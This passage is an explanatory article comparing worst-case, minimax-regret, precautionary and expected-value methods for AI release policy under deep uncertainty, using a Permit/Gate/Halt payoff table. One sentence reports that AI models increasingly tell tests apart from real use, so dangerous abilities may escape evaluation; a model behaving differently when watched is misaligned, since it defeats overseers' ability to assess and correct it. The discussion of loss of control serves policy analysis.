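# Worst-case, robust and expected-value methods for setting AI policy under deep uncertainty

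## Why AI policy is a problem of deep uncertainty

Decision making under deep uncertainty is a field of decision analysis for choices in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how the relevant system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. Much of its practice comes from climate adaptation and water supply, where planners commit money long before they know what the weather will be. Governments must similarly decide whether companies may release powerful general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and on what conditions, before there are agreed probabilities for the harms and benefits. Methods for such choices include worst-case rules, expected value, robust decision making and info-gap theory, which can lead to different policies.

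### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of policies, states, outcomes and probabilities. A policy is a course of action open to the decision maker, such as allowing a product or banning it. A state is one way the world might turn out, which the decision maker does not control. An outcome is the result of a given policy in a given state, scored from worse to better. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, arranges the first three in a table with a row for each policy, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell. In Helgeson's example of roulette, the bets are the policies, the slots on the wheel are the states, and a bet on thirteen wins only if the ball lands there.

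Roulette involves known risk. The gambler can list every slot, knows what each bet pays and can work out the odds. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) recounts how the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk in 1921 from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or do not exist. Ambiguity is the simplest form of uncertainty, in which the decision maker can list the possible states of the world and value the outcomes, but has no probabilities for the states.

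Some economists, including Dominitz and Manski (2025) in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use "deep uncertainty" as a synonym for ambiguity. The policy researchers who popularized the phrase define it more broadly. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* says it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the conceptual models that describe a system, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The broader meaning is more useful for AI policy because a government that faces only ambiguity can write down a decision table that everyone accepts, while under deep uncertainty the parties may also dispute which columns belong in the table and what numbers belong in the cells.

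Disagreement can create deep uncertainty just as ignorance can. If two ministers are each confident in their forecasts, but the forecasts conflict and neither can persuade the other, their government still faces deep uncertainty.

### Where the disagreements about AI lie

Much AI regulation uses the language of known risk. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers that run from minimal to unacceptable risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects that such schemes presuppose a probability for each harm, and that nobody has explained how to calculate it. Tiers can work without those probabilities because a legislator can rank uses by how bad a failure would be. But calling them tiers of "risk" implies more knowledge of the probabilities than the evidence supports.

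The trouble begins with models of progress, in the sense of theories about what drives it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 experts guided, present four scenarios for AI in 2030 and treat all of them as plausible. Progress might stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate until systems match or surpass people at cognitive work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which drew up the scenarios, gave each one a historical precedent:

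- the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 and levelled off around 1960
- the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed once researchers had made the easy finds
- Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades
- DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020

Two analysts can look at the same evidence and prepare for different futures if one thinks AI resembles aircraft and the other thinks it resembles DNA sequencing.

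New data have not resolved the uncertainty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, had unusually close access to the developer Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

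Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the same assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress would then be self-reinforcing. For Davidson, self-reinforcing progress depends on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back however much AI labour became available. Davidson judges that the doubled pace rules out the strongest version of the view that computing power limits research, but leaves room for a bottleneck later. Measuring today's pace more precisely would not settle the question, because the dispute is about cause and effect.

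The probability of an AI catastrophe is also hard to estimate because nobody has found a set of comparable past cases that others accept. Statisticians call such a set a reference class; an insurer pricing fire cover, for example, uses the records of similar houses. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), point to the short historical record, the speed at which models change, and the weak link between a system's behaviour in tests and its behaviour after release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws lessons for crisis planning from nuclear accidents and pandemics, two possible reference classes, but observes that AI incidents often lack their clear boundaries. For example, a cyberattack might cascade into a biosafety failure at a research laboratory, which would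 be hard to classify as one kind of disaster.

Engineers can often assess a system that has no track record by reasoning from its design. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), AI developers cannot do this with any confidence, because training fits a model's internal variables to data and leaves developers without a complete blueprint of its logic. Without a track record or a complete blueprint, experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Bengio and colleagues write that some consider human extinction through loss of control over AI plausible, while others hold that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The probabilities that experts offer are therefore also in dispute.

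People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about policy. One may care most about getting a useful medical system to patients a year sooner, another about avoiding a small chance of irreversible loss. Bengio and colleagues note that the level of risk people find acceptable may vary between regions, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among its regulatory gaps. Laboratory work will not supply those definitions. Nordström distinguishes uncertainty about facts, which more information might resolve, from uncertainty about values, which more information may not reduce.

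Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that the length of task they could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace the length more than triples within a year, so a regulator who relied on the 30-minute figure would soon be planning for systems weaker than the ones in use. Updating such figures may also be getting harder, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. Progress may also be uneven. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI documents a clear acceleration on several measures but cautions that progress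 may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change fast, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

Rules based on computing power illustrate the danger of acting early. Some governance schemes impose duties on developers according to how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computing power while it answers, so the amount used in training is a less reliable guide to what the model can do. A legislature that had written a threshold for training computing power into law would have to amend it, but major legislation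 typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

Waiting for conclusive evidence can be dangerous. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The most conclusive evidence on that question would be an attack. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the general point that the chance to act may have passed before the evidence becomes conclusive.

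More time does not guarantee better evidence, either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, and that developers keep much of what they know to themselves. A government also cannot escape the dilemma by commissioning a better forecast and planning around it. According to Mengesha, that approach fails under deep uncertainty when the parties deadlock over the assumptions, or when they agree on a plan and the future differs from what they planned for. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise concludes that public governance cannot depend on one forecast of progress through 2030.

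The dilemma comes with no method for resolving it. A government can repeal a bad rule, though slowly, but it cannot recall a model once a developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. How much weight that difference deserves depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be, which was the original point of disagreement. Calls for evidence-based policy do not settle how much evidence is enough or who must supply it. Waiting is also a policy choice, because where the law places no conditions on release, a government that postpones its decision allows unconditional release in the meantime.

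### An example: Permit, Gate or Halt

To compare the methods, suppose a government must choose among three policies for a new generation of AI systems. Permit lets developers release the systems without conditions. Gate allows release only after tests and with safeguards in place. Halt forbids release. Gate and Halt have counterparts in current debate. *Guardrails for growth* lists both pre-release safety evidence and a power to stop as gaps.

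The government does not know which of three states it is in. In the Benign state, the AI systems work much as their developers intend and misuse stays minor. In the Harmful state, they cause serious damage, for example through fraud or cyberattacks, but society can recover. In the Catastrophic state, they are capable of damage so large that it could be permanent. The states describe how dangerous the technology is, which the government cannot choose. If the last state were defined as "a catastrophe occurs", the government's policy would affect its probability. This would violate independence between acts and states, which Helgeson gives as an example of what formal decision models require.

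The outcomes below measure net benefit to society in arbitrary units. They are illustrations and not estimates of anything.

| Policy | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 400 | 50 | −1000 |
| Gate | 320 | 150 | −300 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the Benign state, Gate yields 80 less than Permit because tests take time and safeguards restrict some legitimate uses. In the Harmful state, Gate leaves society 100 better off than Permit. In the Catastrophic state, it cuts the loss from 1000 to 300. Some loss remains because tests miss some dangerous models and safeguards sometimes fail; Bengio and colleagues state that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. Informed people would probably dispute the 300 more than any other value in the table. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026)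 consulted 24 experts on measures like these because it remains uncertain how well the measures work.

Halt gives up the benefits and scores zero in the two milder states. It still loses 100 in the Catastrophic state because a government can forbid release only within its own jurisdiction, and others may build the system anyway. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies often deploy in one country what they developed in another. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset may also be reluctant to slow down if they believe their rivals will not. The loss is smaller than Gate's on the assumption that a domestic ban removes much of the country's exposure. For simplicity, the example leaves out any lesser harm that might cross the border in the Harmful state.

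The table's columns have no probabilities. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* describes this situation, in which people can list plausible futures but can't rank them by likelihood. The table is simpler than reality, though, because everyone is assumed to accept the outcomes, so it represents ambiguity. It becomes a case of deep uncertainty in the full sense once someone disputes a number or wants to add a column for another future.

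### Dominance, and why it does not settle the choice

A decision maker can discard some policies without judging how likely each state of the world is. Policy *d* dominates policy *c* if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In Dominitz and Manski's notation, where *w*(*c*, *s*) is the welfare from policy *c* in state *s*, this means *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) for every *s* and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) for some *s*. Almost all researchers agree that a decision maker should reject a dominated policy.

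A government that demanded test reports but never read them would take on the burden of Gate and get only the protection of Permit, with outcomes of 320, 50 and −1000. Permit does better in the Benign state and equally well in the other two, so nobody has a reason to demand reports that will go unread, whatever they believe about AI.

None of the three policies in the table can be ruled out so easily, because Permit is best in the Benign state, Gate in the Harmful state and Halt in the Catastrophic state. Gate is second-best in the Benign and Catastrophic states, and Permit is second-best in the Harmful state.

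This result depends on which states the government considers possible. If it removes the Catastrophic column, both Permit and Gate dominate Halt, so the case for a ban fails whatever probabilities the remaining states have. If it removes the Benign column, Gate dominates Permit. Much of the argument about AI policy consists of each side trying to remove a column. Dominitz and Manski warn that people who exclude states out of unfounded conviction, which they call "incredible certitude", will reject policies that deserve consideration. They also warn that people who include every imaginable state throw away credible information. The evidence does not justify removing the Benign column, or the Catastrophic one, since experts remain divided over whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all.

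The government therefore needs another rule for choosing among undominated policies. Decision theory does not supply a uniquely correct one; Dominitz and Manski hold that there are at most reasonable ways to choose. Under worst-case and precautionary rules, the government guards against the gravest outcomes, or against the largest shortfall from what it could have achieved, without first settling how likely they are. Under expected value, it weights each policy's possible outcomes by their probabilities, adds them up and compares the totals. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts test each policy against many simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. In info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, they start from a best estimate and rank policies by how wrong it can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

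## Worst-case rules: maximin, the precautionary principle and minimax regret

Maximin guards against the worst outcomes, and minimax regret guards against the largest shortfall from the best available policy. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental law, is much less precise. Some of its defenders have used maximin or minimax regret to give it a definite meaning.

### Maximin

A decision maker using maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Dominitz and Manski, who cite the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 study of the rule, express it in two steps. The decision maker first finds the minimum of *w*(*c*, *s*) over all states *s* for each policy *c*, then chooses the policy with the highest minimum.

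All three policies in the example do worst in the Catastrophic state, with outcomes of −1000 for Permit, −300 for Gate and −100 for Halt, so Halt is the maximin choice. The rule doesn't use the probability of a catastrophe. A minister who gave the Catastrophic state a 50% chance would have to choose Halt, and so would one who gave it a one-in-a-billion chance, as long as both kept that state in the table. Compared with Gate, Halt is 200 better in the Catastrophic state but 320 worse in the Benign state and 150 worse in the Harmful state.

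The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that maximin only requires a decision maker to rank the outcomes from worse to better, without measuring how far apart they are. Ministers who disputed Gate's loss of 300 could therefore still agree on what maximin recommends, if they all thought the loss was larger than Halt's 100.

Ignoring the distances can also lead to poor choices. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, the first option yields 7 or 6 and the second yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a related problem in public planning. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin selects whichever does slightly less badly there, even if it is much worse in every other scenario.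 A government would face this problem if it expected a foreign AI catastrophe to hit it almost equally hard whatever it did at home.

### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in a theory of justice, regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, later turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. Gardiner illustrates the appeal of maximin with two options. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to take the second. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the conditions under which Rawls and Gardiner would use the rule:

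- The decision maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The policies that maximin rejects have outcomes that one can hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic. Gardiner added this condition to exclude threats that are merely imaginable.

AI policy comes close to meeting the condition that probabilities are unknown. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But he also thinks that regulators rarely lack probabilities altogether. More often they can set bounds, for example by judging that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. Narrow bounds weaken the case for maximin. If officials knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and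 0.05%, the rule would still require them to eliminate that chance, almost regardless of what they had to give up.

The realism condition is also plausible for AI, although experts are divided. It is less clear that the rejected policies have unacceptable outcomes. Permit's −1000 probably qualifies, but maximin also rejects Gate, so a loss of 300 would have to be unacceptable too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable. A government would therefore need a reason to call −300 unacceptable and −100 acceptable.

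The condition that gains matter little is the least plausible one for AI. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it, because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible even for climate policy, and notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In the example, a government that chose Halt over Gate would give up 320 in the Benign state. If that included earlier medical treatments, the government could not plausibly claim to care little about the loss.

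A defender of maximin can follow Aldred, whose proposal the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, and take the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large, could outweigh them. Human extinction is an obvious candidate. However, this argument works only if the chosen policy rules out the terrible outcome, and Halt does not, because others may build the system abroad.

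Sunstein argues that if a society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe at almost no cost, it should obviously do so, and it hardly needs maximin to justify the choice. But if removing the danger is expensive, the condition about gains fails and maximin needs some other defence. The expense can also add up, so a society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary dangers that were 90% likely to occur.

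Economists have long objected that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Anderson and Zachary show mathematically that as a decision maker's risk aversion grows without limit, the worst scenario comes to dominate the calculation, however small its probability. Sunstein replies that the objection presupposes probabilities that the decision maker lacks. His reply holds for a government that has no probabilities, but not for one that can put narrow bounds on them.

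Sunstein would decide whether to follow maximin by looking at how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much the decision maker loses by avoiding it. Officials can often judge both without probabilities. In the example, moving from Permit to Gate improves the worst case by 700. The outcome is 80 worse in the Benign state and 100 better in the Harmful state, so the case for caution is strong. Moving from Gate to Halt improves the worst case by only 200, and the outcome is 320 worse in the Benign state and 150 worse in the Harmful state. A government could reasonably follow maximin as far as Gate and stop there.

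Past applications give some reason for humility. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

### Tokson's argument for a maximin approach to AI

Several commentators have argued that governments should not act on catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers them with an argument that has four premises:

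1. Nobody can calculate the risks and benefits of advanced AI precisely.
2. AI nevertheless poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm.
3. When a technology with uncertain costs and benefits poses such a risk, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome.
4. Regulating AI would meaningfully reduce the risk.

Tokson concludes that governments should regulate the technology now rather than leave it alone or wait until its costs and benefits are easier to measure.

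Tokson and the commentators agree on the first premise. For the second, Tokson relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10% to human extinction or something equivalent. Tokson calls the figure a best guess and defends such estimates by pointing to historical precedents. The two premises are in some tension, because officials who trust the 10% figure have a probability to calculate with and less need for maximin, while officials who don't trust it need other grounds for calling the risk nontrivial. The best answer is probably that a rough estimate can show a threat to be realistic, as Gardiner requires, without being precise enough for a cost-benefit calculation.

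The third premise is easier to challenge. Tokson says that a maximin strategy can maximise welfare in these situations and that the general approach is widely held among scholars of regulation. But the premise omits the condition that the decision maker has little to lose, which is the condition AI fits worst. Tokson also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impeded probably outweighed the harms. This concession is sensible, but a strict follower of maximin could not make it, because the rule gives no weight to benefits outside the worst case.

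The fourth premise is empirical. A law might fail to improve the worst case if tests missed the most dangerous systems or if developers moved to countries with weaker rules.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not settle how strict regulation should be. Tokson supports meaningful regulation and describes a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models as a small step in the right direction. If Permit and Gate were the only options, maximin would support this kind of measure, because Gate's worst-case loss is 300 and Permit's is 1000. If Halt is also an option, the same premises lead to a ban. To justify choosing Gate over Halt, a government has to consider what would be lost under a ban, which maximin leaves out.

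### The precautionary principle

The basic idea of the precautionary principle is "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded signs of danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Governments adopted one of the most quoted versions of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote another at the Wingspread Conference in 1998.

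| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that triggers it | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence required | Less than full scientific certainty | Less than a fully established link between cause and effect |
| Response | Governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Governments should take precautionary measures, after an open process that examines all the alternatives |
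| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

The two versions differ most in the response they call for. Under Rio, a government may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it may still decline to act because the measures cost too much. Wingspread also makes the threat a reason to act. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, calls these the weak and strong forms of the principle.

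Lawyers have begun to extend the principle from the environment to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law because the scientific debate remains unsettled. It criticizes opponents of regulation for using the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore the threat, an inference the Rio version of the principle rejects.

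Before applying any version of the precautionary principle, a government must decide how serious the threatened harm has to be, how strong the evidence for it has to be, and what to do once both thresholds are met. Suppose the government in the example acts only if the damage could be permanent and there is a credible possibility that it will occur. The Catastrophic state meets the harm threshold, but the Harmful state does not. Whether the Catastrophic state is credible enough depends on how strict the evidence threshold is. If both thresholds are met, a government that has to minimise the possible damage must choose Halt. One that has to take cost-effective measures has a better case for Gate, which removes most of the loss at a much lower cost. Supporters of the principle can therefore disagree about whether to ban a technology.

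Deep uncertainty makes the evidence threshold especially hard to apply. In the debate about whether some AI systems might be sentient, one proposal is that developers should take fairly cheap measures to protect any system with a significant probability of sentience. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) objects that people cannot apply this principle with confidence if they do not know whether a system's probability is above the threshold. The same objection applies to a rule that covers any AI system with, say, at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

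One way around the problem is to define the evidence threshold without probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the precautionary principle by Resnik, which says that people should take reasonable measures against serious and plausible threats. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which may appeal to precedent, analogy or coherence with existing knowledge. This makes the threshold easier to discuss, but people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe are likely to disagree about its plausibility too.

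Other writers lower the threshold by giving more weight to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas. Critics reply that anyone who systematically discounts one kind of evidence will form distorted beliefs. Defenders answer that regulators may use a different standard from scientists, because scientists seek the truth while regulators mainly seek to avoid harm.

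Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the precautionary principle can help much with AI policy. It accepts that AI meets the harm threshold but doubts that it meets the evidence threshold. It adds that even if the principle did apply, it would not make the balance of risks and benefits any more certain. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's core version of the principle captures people's intuitions about the standard cases, and proposes a collection of different precautionary practices instead.

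### Whether precaution forbids every course

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the strong principle is incoherent. Its supporters presume that any activity that threatens harm should be regulated, but regulation can cause harm too. Ethics Unwrapped recounts the objection and gives the examples of vaccine development and protein-structure modelling, both of which AI has advanced. If strict rules had delayed that work, patients might have suffered. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both the release of AI systems and the rules against releasing them. In the three-policy example, each policy has a negative outcome in at least one state, so a principle triggered by any possible loss would rule out all of them.

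Sunstein also explains the principle's popularity in psychological terms. People tend to dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice the damage a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would lose by forgoing it. Many also assume that natural things are safer than artificial ones, although some natural things, such as tobacco, are dangerous. These tendencies may explain the principle's appeal, but they do not show that it is wrong.

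Defenders can reply that the response should be proportionate. Resnik's "reasonable measures" must be effective, suited to the nature of the threat and cost-effective. A government that followed this version would compare the harm its rules prevented with the harm they caused, and it could choose Gate without having to show that Gate was harmless. But this brings the principle close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so critics may say that it is redundant. The principle would still add something if it required governments to consider threats that cost-benefit analysts leave out because they can't assign them a probability.

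Another of Resnik's criteria, consistency, leads to a separate reply to Sunstein's objection. A government can apply the same thresholds to the remedy as to the activity. If it regulates AI because permanent damage is a credible possibility, it must check whether the regulation could credibly cause permanent damage too. In the example, a halt forgoes up to 400 in benefits but does not cause a catastrophe itself, so a principle with a high harm threshold would forbid Permit without forbidding Halt. Someone who believed that a halt would leave the country defenceless against foreign AI systems would enter a much larger loss in Halt's row, and the principle might then forbid both. Sunstein's objection is strongest against versions with low thresholds, because almost every policy carries some risk of minor harm.

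In reply, Buchak replaces the principle with a theory of reasonable attitudes to risk. Standard decision theory weights the utility, or value, of each outcome by its probability. Buchak argues that a cautious person may reasonably give worse outcomes more weight than that. Suppose someone is choosing between music school and law school. Success as a musician has a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.1, success as a lawyer has a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.99, and failure in either career has a utility of 0. The standard calculation slightly favors music school, by 1 to 0.99. A cautious person might square the probability of success before multiplying, which favors law school by 0.9801 to 0.1.

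Under this theory, better outcomes still count. If success in music had a utility of 100, even the cautious person would choose music school. Maximin corresponds to the extreme attitude that gives a better outcome no weight unless it is certain. Buchak regards a wide range of less extreme attitudes as reasonable. She holds that someone deciding for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Since climate policy affects future people who cannot be consulted, Buchak concludes that governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

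This answers Sunstein's objection better than the other replies do, because it counts the cost of precautions and still explains why a government might pay a lot for them. But a government that adopted Buchak's approach for AI would have to estimate the probability of the Catastrophic state, which users of worst-case rules hoped to avoid. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) nevertheless maintains that risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If that is right, the principle is not mainly a rule for cases where probabilities are unknown.

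### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and criticised maximin for its pessimism. He suggested using regret instead. A policy's regret in a given state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any available policy would have achieved in that state. In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, the regret of policy *c* in state *s* is the maximum of *w*(*d*, *s*) over all available policies *d*, minus *w*(*c*, *s*). The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

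In the example, the best outcomes are 400 in the Benign state, 150 in the Harmful state and −100 in the Catastrophic state. A policy's regret in each state is the best outcome for that state minus the policy's own outcome.

| Policy | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Permit | 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Gate | 80 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Halt | 400 | 150 | 0 | 400 |

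Minimax regret picks Gate. Halt does worse than Gate because the benefits it forgoes in the Benign state now count as a loss.

Manski has argued for minimax regret because a policy's maximum regret measures how far it can fall short of the best choice, whatever the true state. Regret also leaves out losses that the government cannot influence. If a catastrophe abroad added 5000 to the country's losses under every policy, no regret in the table would change. According to Anderson and Zachary, the rule is also popular among public planners because their decisions can be worth a great deal to individual firms, and a fixed procedure without probabilities protects the planners from suspicions of favouritism. In Anderson and Zachary's randomly generated problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, minimax regret also produced a slightly lower average cost than the worst-case rule,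 at 0.329 against 0.343 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Minimax regret requires more information than maximin, because calculating regret means subtracting one outcome from another, and both must be measured. The choice therefore depends on the disputed loss under Gate in the Catastrophic state. Gate remains the choice as long as that loss is smaller than 500. At 500, its largest regret would be 400, the same as Halt's.

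Supporters of precaution disagree about which rule expresses it better. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because, he argues, taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is not, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it alone, so minimax regret favours treatment. Maximin can therefore count against intervention, and it would count against AI regulation if the worst imaginable outcome were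 a catastrophe that the regulation had failed to prevent, plus the cost of the regulation.

Both rules depend heavily on a few extreme states. In the example, a government could delete the Harmful column without changing any policy's worst outcome or largest regret. Anderson and Zachary found the same pattern in a real decision. In 2015 the operator of Great Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme alone determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing the other 17 would not have affected the recommendation, provided the changes did not make them more extreme. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid having to choose probabilities largely end up having to choose extreme scenarios instead. This is a serious limitation for AI policy, because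 experts dispute whether the most extreme AI scenario is possible at all.

### How an unused option can change the choice

Another weakness of minimax regret is menu dependence, which means that adding a policy nobody chooses can change which of the other policies comes out best. Theorists have known about this since Savage's paper.

Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, Accelerate, under which the government subsidises rapid release and suspends existing safety rules. Its outcomes are 1300 in the Benign state, −100 in the Harmful state and −3000 in the Catastrophic state. Accelerate raises the best outcome in the Benign state from 400 to 1300, which adds 900 to every other policy's regret in that state.

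| Policy | Benign | Harmful | Catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerate | 0 | 250 | 2900 | 2900 |
| Permit | 900 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Gate | 980 | 0 | 200 | 980 |
| Halt | 1300 | 150 | 0 | 1300 |

Minimax regret rejects Accelerate, which has by far the largest regret. But adding Accelerate changes the rule's choice from Gate to Permit, whose largest regret is now 900, compared with 980 for Gate. Nothing about Permit or Gate has changed, and a government that compared only those two would still prefer Gate. Maximin does not have this problem and still picks Halt when Accelerate is added.

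A supporter of minimax regret could answer that the new option is relevant because, if Accelerate is available, a government that chooses Gate gives up 980 in the Benign state. But it is hard to see why that should favour Permit over Gate. Permit is still only 80 better than Gate in the Benign state and 700 worse in the Catastrophic state.

Menu dependence also allows manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable alternative. Permit, Gate and Halt are each best in one state, so in principle campaigners for any of the three could get it chosen by proposing the right extra option. Anderson and Zachary warn of this danger where competing firms propose the projects a planner must choose between.

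A government could try to prevent manipulation by fixing the list of policies before the analysis begins, or by excluding any policy with an intolerable worst case. The second approach would remove Accelerate, but it would require agreement on what is intolerable and might also remove Permit. Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, since a single extreme proposal has less effect on the median. They also prove that, with three or more options, any rule that combines regrets continuously and avoids menu dependence gives the same choices as minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A government that uses regret must therefore accept either menu dependence or probabilities.

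### Minimax regret in climate policy

Climate economists have applied minimax regret on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) uses it to choose a path for reducing carbon dioxide emissions when experts disagree about which model of the climate and the economy is right.

They built 100 model structures from published work by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the economic damage from warming. For each structure they calculated the path of emission cuts that would give the highest expected welfare if that structure were correct, which produced 100 candidate policies. They then calculated the regret of every policy in every structure, a total of 10,000 combinations. Within each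 structure they averaged over uncertain quantities to which they could assign probabilities, but they assigned no probabilities to the structures themselves.

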